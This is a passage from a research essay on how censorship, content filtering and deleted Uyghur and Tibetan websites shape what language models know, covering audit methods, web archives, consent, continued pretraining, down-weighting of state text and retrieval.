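Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. For example, they would have kept a flagged sentence that compares a fictional drag queen to Sylvia Rivera, the Stonewall activist. They agreed with each other on 85% of their judgments, but two people cannot represent everyone's idea of harm. The team also deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% does not apply to all flagged text.

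The sample was entirely in English, so the audit can't show whether filters remove more text about Uyghurs or Tibetans, or whether they do so in Chinese. A researcher could test this by counting documents before and after filtering. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a raw crawl holds 5,000 Chinese documents about the matched group and 900 about the persecuted one, and filtering leaves 2,500 and 450. The filters removed half the documents about each group, so they did not create the imbalance. If the raw crawl instead held 5,000 and 4,000 documents and the same numbers remained after filtering, the filters would have caused most of the imbalance.

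The researcher also needs dated records of the closures, such as the Wayback Machine's copies of the Diyarim and Salkin home pages, because a low raw count doesn't prove that pages were deleted.

In China, a loss at the filtering stage may still result from government policy, because companies there have to screen their training data. Guardrails can reflect government priorities too. When Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classified sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, 22.8% of its unsafe labels were for "politically sensitive" content. A developer who used it to clean training text could lose political writing that the filters would have let through.

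To explain errors and omissions, the researcher should look at the filters a developer applied before training, because guardrails that only screen a finished model's answers cannot cause gaps in what the model knows.

### Choosing facts when the records are gone

An audit needs agreed answers, but erasure destroys many of the records that could provide them. Even for atrocities with a large scholarly literature, experts have trouble writing a reliable answer key. Ulloa and colleagues list "no" as the right answer to whether the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, committed genocide against the Vietnamese there, yet they note in a footnote that the tribunal in Cambodia found that the Khmer Rouge had. They also asked whether the estimate of about 80,000 deaths at the Majdanek camp is exaggerated. They counted it as an error when Google's Gemini replied in German that the estimate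 is slightly too high and gave 78,000, a figure that a historian had published in 2005.

The sources used to write an audit's reference answers can bias its results. Makhortykh and colleagues based their answers on Western and Ukrainian experts on the Holocaust and published the sources for each one so that others could check them. Ortu and colleagues did not work with professional historians and relied mostly on English-language or Western academic literature. They released all their reference accounts and expect some bias in them. If an audit of what models know about Uyghurs took all its facts from English reports, it would favour the models' English answers and exaggerate the effect of missing Chinese text.

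Official sources also have gaps. Kazemi and colleagues compared versions of the World Values Survey and found that the one used in China was missing 18 questions, including some about elections and civil war. An auditor who relied on that version would have no reference answers on some of the subjects where censorship matters most.

For disputed numbers, the auditor can accept a range. Makhortykh and colleagues counted ChatGPT's estimate of 30,000 to 60,000 Jews killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941 as partly correct, since the established figure is about 33,000. If sources disagree about what happened, the question belongs in a separate set, where the best answer reports who makes each claim and on what evidence. In that set, a model would lose marks for giving only the official death toll for July 2009 without saying whose figure it was.

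Facts whose records have disappeared completely are harder to include. If the auditor uses only facts that can still be checked, the test will miss the most thorough erasure, as the word-embedding test did when it dropped words that were missing from one encyclopedia. Interviews could recover some of these facts. People who used Diyarim may remember who ran a forum or what its members argued about, and several of them could confirm an answer independently. A model's failures on such questions would help to show how much has been lost, but its developer could hardly have prevented them, so these questions need a separate score. Some answers would also name people who are still in China, and the auditor might have to keep those answers private.

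### Testing in languages with few available speakers

Measuring a gap requires people who can translate the questions and read the answers. *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of cultural knowledge, used 15 volunteers for 14 languages, with a single speaker for Kazakh. With only one speaker of a language, a team cannot see where speakers disagree or catch that person's mistakes. Uyghur and Tibetan speakers outside China may also hesitate to take part if they have relatives there.

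Small choices in translation can matter. Ulloa and colleagues prepared two Khmer versions of two questions, one with the standard word for the Vietnamese and one with a common derogatory word. The language of the instructions also matters. When Elsafoury and Hartmann asked the model Aya to label sentences in Egyptian Arabic as hateful or not, 99% of its replies were unusable when the instructions were in Arabic and 37% when they were in English. An auditor who saw only the Arabic results might mistake a failure to follow instructions for ignorance of the subject.

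Researchers often save time by having another language model score the answers. This can work in English, where Ortu and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three model judges agreed with that of five people 86% of the time on 30 responses. It worked less well in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), three native speakers and several model judges rated texts from 1 to 5. The speakers rated the quality of the Bashkir at 3.82 for a version of YandexGPT and 2.33 for GPT-2, a much older model, but the model judges put GPT-2 slightly ahead.

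Multiple-choice questions avoid the need to judge free text, but they reward guessing and can hide a model's failure to write in the language being tested. In *TUMLU*, models usually chose the right answers even in Turkic languages they had not officially been trained on, but when they had to write, they often answered in a similar language with more training data. An auditor working in Uyghur would have to decide in advance whether a correct answer in Turkish counts.

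## Ways to correct gaps and slants

An audit can show that a model has little information about Uyghur life and that the relevant pages disappeared before crawlers reached them, but it doesn't supply the missing text. To fill the gap, a developer first has to find writing that still exists.

### What the archives hold

The Ivy Plus Libraries Confederation (IPLC), a group of American university libraries, opened the Uyghur Human Rights Web Archive in 2021. It preserves sites that document the repression and displacement of Uyghurs and other peoples of Xinjiang. *IPLC Launches the Uyghur Human Rights Web Archive* (2021) lists the sites' creators as including news agencies, charities, government agencies, financial institutions and political parties, working in many countries and languages. A model trained on this archive would learn much about the camps in Xinjiang, though probably more from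 people writing about Uyghurs than from Uyghurs themselves.

The Central Asian Web Archive is closer to what the Uyghur web used to be. The Center for Research Libraries in Chicago built it with the university library in Göttingen, Germany, to save sites from Xinjiang in the region's own languages and sites by Uyghurs in exile, according to the center's *Central Asian Web Archive*. Tahir Mutällip Qahiri, a native Uyghur speaker, did much of the work and described it in *Building a Web Archive Central Asia* (2022). The project began by collecting over 700 addresses, and by January 2022 the archive contained 112 major sites. They include a cosmetics company's site because research on dying languages has found that words in such fields disappear first. Qahiri also saved web directories because they list Uyghur sites that had already been deleted.

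The Central Asian Web Archive also holds a Uyghur recipe site, a job portal, an exile site where Uyghur doctors give advice, and the blog of a Uyghur woman in Tokyo who translates Japanese children's books. MC² contains many news articles but little everyday writing of this kind.

But much of the archive is official. It contains more than 14,000 newspaper pages, 8,152 of them from a single Kazakh-language daily. Another 40 catalogue records are for the website of Xinjiang's Party Commission. One of these covers a section called, in Qahiri's translation, "Our future will be even more beautiful: education and training in professional skills". China's government describes the camps as vocational training centres, so this section probably gives the government's account of them. A developer who trained a model on the unsorted archive would teach it that account in fluent Uyghur.

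The copies are also incomplete. Captures of Uyghur pages from before 2020 usually have dead links, and the first test crawls missed many PDFs. Since April 2021 the Uyghur edition of *Xinjiang Daily* has shown its issues as embedded pictures, which are hard to crawl. The money then ran out, and the project saved nothing after December 31, 2021. Character-recognition software could recover text from the pictures. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* used such software on printed Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian test papers, though linguists had to correct its mistakes.

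An archive that started in 2020 could not capture the forums that disappeared in 2009. Political repression is only one of the threats. In the same volume, Özkan lists a Russian site with books in the languages of five northern peoples of Sakha. The site was online when Özkan submitted the chapter but had gone by publication, leaving only the Wayback Machine's copy.

Exile publishers can add political writing that nobody could have published in Xinjiang. One Uyghur news site in Istanbul covers human rights, literature and history. Another, run by the East Turkistan Information Center from Germany, published in Uyghur, Chinese, Turkish, German and English, according to UT Libraries' *The World Uyghur Network News*. Tibetan has a much larger source in the BDRC archive, which holds over 200,000 volumes of canonical texts, according to *Tibetan Language and AI* (2025). These texts could teach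 a model a great deal about classical Tibetan and religious thought, but nothing about recent online debates among Tibetans.

### Permission to train

A library's copy of a page doesn't give a developer permission to train on it, because the author normally still owns the copyright. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows research organisations to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and allows others to do the same unless the owner has reserved the right. Lawyers dispute how far these rules cover generative models. In the United States, a developer would have to rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case. A university project in Göttingen would therefore probably have a stronger legal position than a company in California.

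Website owners usually state their objections to crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) describe as voluntary and non-enforceable. Another flaw is that the owner of a deleted site can no longer edit the file. The founder of a forum that closed in 2009 had no chance to object to AI training, so the lack of an objection can't count as consent.

The Library of Congress is more careful with its own web archive. According to its *For Site Owners*, it notifies the owner of each site before archiving it, except for government sites, and in some cases asks permission. This wouldn't work well for the Uyghur forums, because some of the owners went to prison and a message from a foreign library could endanger those who are free. Exile publishers can answer such a request for their own articles, but they can't consent for a football fan in Kashgar whose post somebody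 copied to their site.

A developer could start with material from publishers who agree to its use and leave out private conversations. The rules in Ivy Plus Libraries Confederation's *Ivy Plus Libraries Web Collecting Program* exclude pages behind logins or paywalls. Excluding such pages protects people who expected privacy, but it also misses most of what Uyghurs have written since they moved from forums to messaging apps.

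### Training on more text

Developers can train an existing model on more text, which is called continued pretraining. They usually mix in some Chinese or English so that the model doesn't lose what it learned earlier.

Zhang and colleagues used MC² to further train a Chinese-English version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They added 3,000 tokens to its vocabulary for each of the four minority languages, because it had hardly any. Averaged across these languages, the trained model sorted 36.9% of texts into the correct one of ten categories. Three multilingual models without this training scored between 9.2% and 10.2%, about the same as guessing. Because these were different models, the gap doesn't show how much the training improved any one model.

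The team did compare the same model with and without MC² when it tested XLM-RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller model. Both versions learned the sorting task from Chinese examples. The table shows their accuracy.

| Language | Original model | After training on MC² |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 32.3% | 52.6% |
| Uyghur | 86.3% | 87.7% |
| Kazakh, Arabic script | 35.8% | 40.3% |
| Mongolian, traditional script | 43.5% | 72.6% |

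The original model gained so little in Uyghur because it had already seen the language in pretraining. The large gains in Tibetan and Mongolian show that a gigabyte or two of text in a language can substantially improve a model that had seen almost none.

These results are now out of date, although developers still use the corpus. *FTibSuite* (2026) uses its Tibetan part to prepare a model that describes images. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) used 200,000 Tibetan texts, some of them from the machine-translated corpus *CUTE*. Yang, Pan and colleagues gathered the largest collection, 72 GB, for *From Curated Data to Scalable Models* (2025) and used it to continue pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Their models did better than others of similar size on a range of Tibetan tests.

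General commercial models have improved too. In *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 68 out of 100 on basic tasks in Uyghur and 66 on knowledge questions. Its knowledge score in Mongolian was only 48. The best models no longer answer at random in these languages, so the content of their training text matters more than it did in 2023.

### Better Uyghur, same slant?

A model can learn spelling and grammar as well from a party newspaper as from a forum, but it also learns the newspaper's claims. No experiment seems to have tested directly whether training on MC² brings a model's account of Xinjiang closer to the official one, but two earlier results suggest that it would. The model trained on Kazakh text from China usually chose answers that fit life in China, and Llama 2 became more favorable to China's government after training on its newspapers.

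The newer corpora don't solve this. Yang and colleagues collected 72 GB, of which 57% is private material that they describe as mainly books and classical works, with no user-generated content. That description is hard to reconcile with another of their tables, which lists just 7.5 GB of the Tibetan text as books and 64.8 GB as web pages. Only 6% of the corpus came from their own crawl of 55 Tibetan sites, and most of that was news. They also applied "sensitive content filtering".

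Zhuang and Sun made *CUTE* by translating part of SkyPile-150B, a collection of Chinese web text that had already undergone "sensitive information filtering". Such filters can target pornography and personal data as well as politics. Even if this one removed nothing political, the Uyghur text in *CUTE* still reflects how the censored Chinese web describes the world. Yang and colleagues translated English educational text instead, so their synthetic Tibetan text should carry less of Beijing's wording, but its content has even less to do with Tibet.

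A fairly cheap experiment could settle whether a model can learn Uyghur without picking up a political slant. Researchers could continue pretraining three copies of one model on equal amounts of Uyghur text, one from party newspapers, one from exile publishers and one from recipes, blogs and job advertisements. If all three copies improved equally at reading Uyghur but differed in how they described the camps, developers would know that a model can learn the language without the slant, and how much ordinary writing that takes.

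### Blocking sites or matching text

Developers can also reduce official text instead of adding other text. The simplest method is to block known government and news sites. According to Waight and colleagues, only 12.2% of the documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX that matched state-scripted news came from such sites. A blocklist would therefore leave about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million matching documents in place. It would remove about 14.4 million documents in total, fewer than 3% of which match a script. Some of the rest are state-controlled news and may have their own slant, but many must be ordinary notices about roads and exams.

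Text matching finds official passages wherever people have copied them, including on a hospital's or a machine manufacturer's site. It needs a collection of known official texts to match against, and it works only within one language, since a Uyghur translation shares no word sequences with its Chinese original. Archived issues of *Xinjiang Daily* could supply the official Uyghur phrases to match against, though they would make poor training text on politics.

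Matching has a cost as well, since a filter would also delete articles that quote official statements to criticise them. Down-weighting is gentler than deletion. If a share $m$ of the documents on some subject match a script, and training uses each of those documents only a fraction $w$ as often as the rest, their share of what the model reads becomes

$$\frac{wm}{wm+1-m}.$$

About 24% of the documents that mention party plenums match. Giving the matching documents a weight of $w=0.1$ lowers their share to about 3%. The model can still learn when a plenum took place and who spoke, but it trains on the official praise much less often.

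Neither method removes the slant completely, because even Chinese web pages without the official passages made Llama 2 more favourable to China's government. A developer also has to replace the missing pages that criticise the government. Waight and colleagues point out that state outlets often keep their articles free while producers of high-quality content increasingly restrict access. Paying independent Chinese-language publishers for their archives would be an obvious response.

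Ahmed and colleagues advise developers to remove sanitized content from training data. That is reasonable for Chinese, where plenty of text would remain, but it could make things worse for Uyghur, because almost everything people publish inside China has passed through censorship or self-censorship. If 70% of a 736 MB Uyghur corpus came from controlled outlets (an invented figure), removing that material would leave 221 MB and delete some Uyghurs' only published writing.

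Source labels avoid this loss. A developer adds a line to each document before training, such as "party newspaper, Urumqi" or "exile site, Istanbul", so that the model can learn who tends to make which claims. These labels are easy to add when the publisher is known, but they miss official wording on unrelated sites, where text matching works best. Developers could sensibly combine the two methods by keeping the documents, labelling them by publisher and using matching to add a second label, "contains official wording". Nobody seems to have tested whether such labels reduce a slant in the answers. A model might learn the labels and still repeat the official account whenever a user doesn't ask about sources.

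### Repairs after pretraining

Tuning is the cheapest repair. Developers write examples of good answers, or have people rank several answers, and train the model to prefer the better ones. This can stop a model from refusing to discuss the camps, but it may only hide a slant that came from the training text, so a user who phrases a question in an unusual way might still get it.

Tuning is also a poor way to fill a gap. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material about biological threats from the training text of 6.9-billion-parameter models to make them safer. The models remained substantially resistant to learning the subject even when the team later trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about it.

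By comparison, all the Uyghur text in MC² comes to about 100 million tokens at the rate of Zhuang and Sun's tokenizer. If the result carries over, adding a small batch of recovered forum threads at the end of training won't make up for their absence earlier. It may not carry over fully, because technical biology is harder to learn than a singer's name, and a model without Uyghur sources has usually still been trained on some English text about Uyghurs. Developers who have recovered text should still put it into the main pretraining run if they can.

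The same models could use the missing information when it was given to them, and retrieval relies on this. Suppose a user asks what farmers in Yengisar county protested about in 2007. A search program divides a collection of documents into short passages. It turns each passage, and the question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The chatbot receives these passages along with the question and can answer, with a link to the source, that an official had forced the farmers to plant beans they couldn't sell.

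Letting a model search for sources requires no new training, and the reader can check the answer. But the search can find only what its collection contains, and a search of the live web will miss the pages whose deletion caused the gap. Search can also introduce a slant, as it does when YandexGPT answers from Russia's edited copy of Wikipedia. A good system would also search the archives and show the user who published each passage.

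Retrieval also depends on somebody asking the right question. A student who requests a short history of Xinjiang won't think to ask about the forum Diyarim, and a model that has never read about it may not search for it. Retrieval is therefore better for supplying particular facts than for correcting a model's general picture of a people.

### Who decides, and who takes the risk

Each of these repairs requires someone to choose sources, and no choice is neutral. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* takes some of its questions from official language tests and translates others from a Chinese safety benchmark, including a task that assesses "value alignment". A developer who raised a model's score on that task could be teaching the model to give answers that Chinese regulators like. An exile organisation or an American company that chose the questions would have its own politics too.

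Developers can't avoid this objection, but they can publish their list of sources and the weight given to each, and let Uyghurs with different views test the result. They can also build a chatbot that says whose account of the camps it is giving, instead of one that aims for a midpoint between accounts. This doesn't require them to decide how much space the government's account deserves.

Outsiders' reports could also take the place of a community's own voice. The easiest text to add is English journalism and human rights research, which is often reliable but concentrates on what was done to Uyghurs. A model trained only on these sources could learn a lot about surveillance and almost nothing about Uyghur humor. The Central Asian Web Archive partly addresses this, because a Uyghur speaker helped choose sites about cooking, children and health as much for their language as for their subject.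 Developers could go further and pay Uyghur and Tibetan writers abroad for new work, although those writers would still be describing life in exile or their homelands from memory.

Recovered text can also hurt the people who wrote it. A post that was harmless in 2008 may look like separatism to police today. Zhang and colleagues replaced email addresses, telephone numbers and identity card numbers in MC² with placeholders, but a woman who describes her village, her job and her brother's arrest could still be identified. A language model is unlikely to repeat word for word a post that appeared only once in its training data, but anyone who downloads the corpus can search it.

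One reason to keep risky material in a retrieval collection with controlled access is that a librarian can delete a document the same day if its author or a relative objects. Waight and colleagues cite evidence that it is difficult to remove a particular influence from a trained model without damaging the model's quality.

Surveillance is the hardest objection to answer. China is reportedly building models to monitor minority languages, and a corpus that can train a chatbot on Uyghur slang would also help censors understand it. Defenders of open corpora can reply that the state doesn't depend on them, because Chinese researchers already have large private collections and companies such as WeChat's owner hold far more informal writing than any foreign library. Keeping MC² secret would therefore have hindered outside researchers more than the police. This argument is weaker for old forum threads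 and exile discussions, which the police may not have in searchable form. Restricting access to the text would help, but once somebody releases an open model that handles Uyghur well, its developers can't control who uses it.
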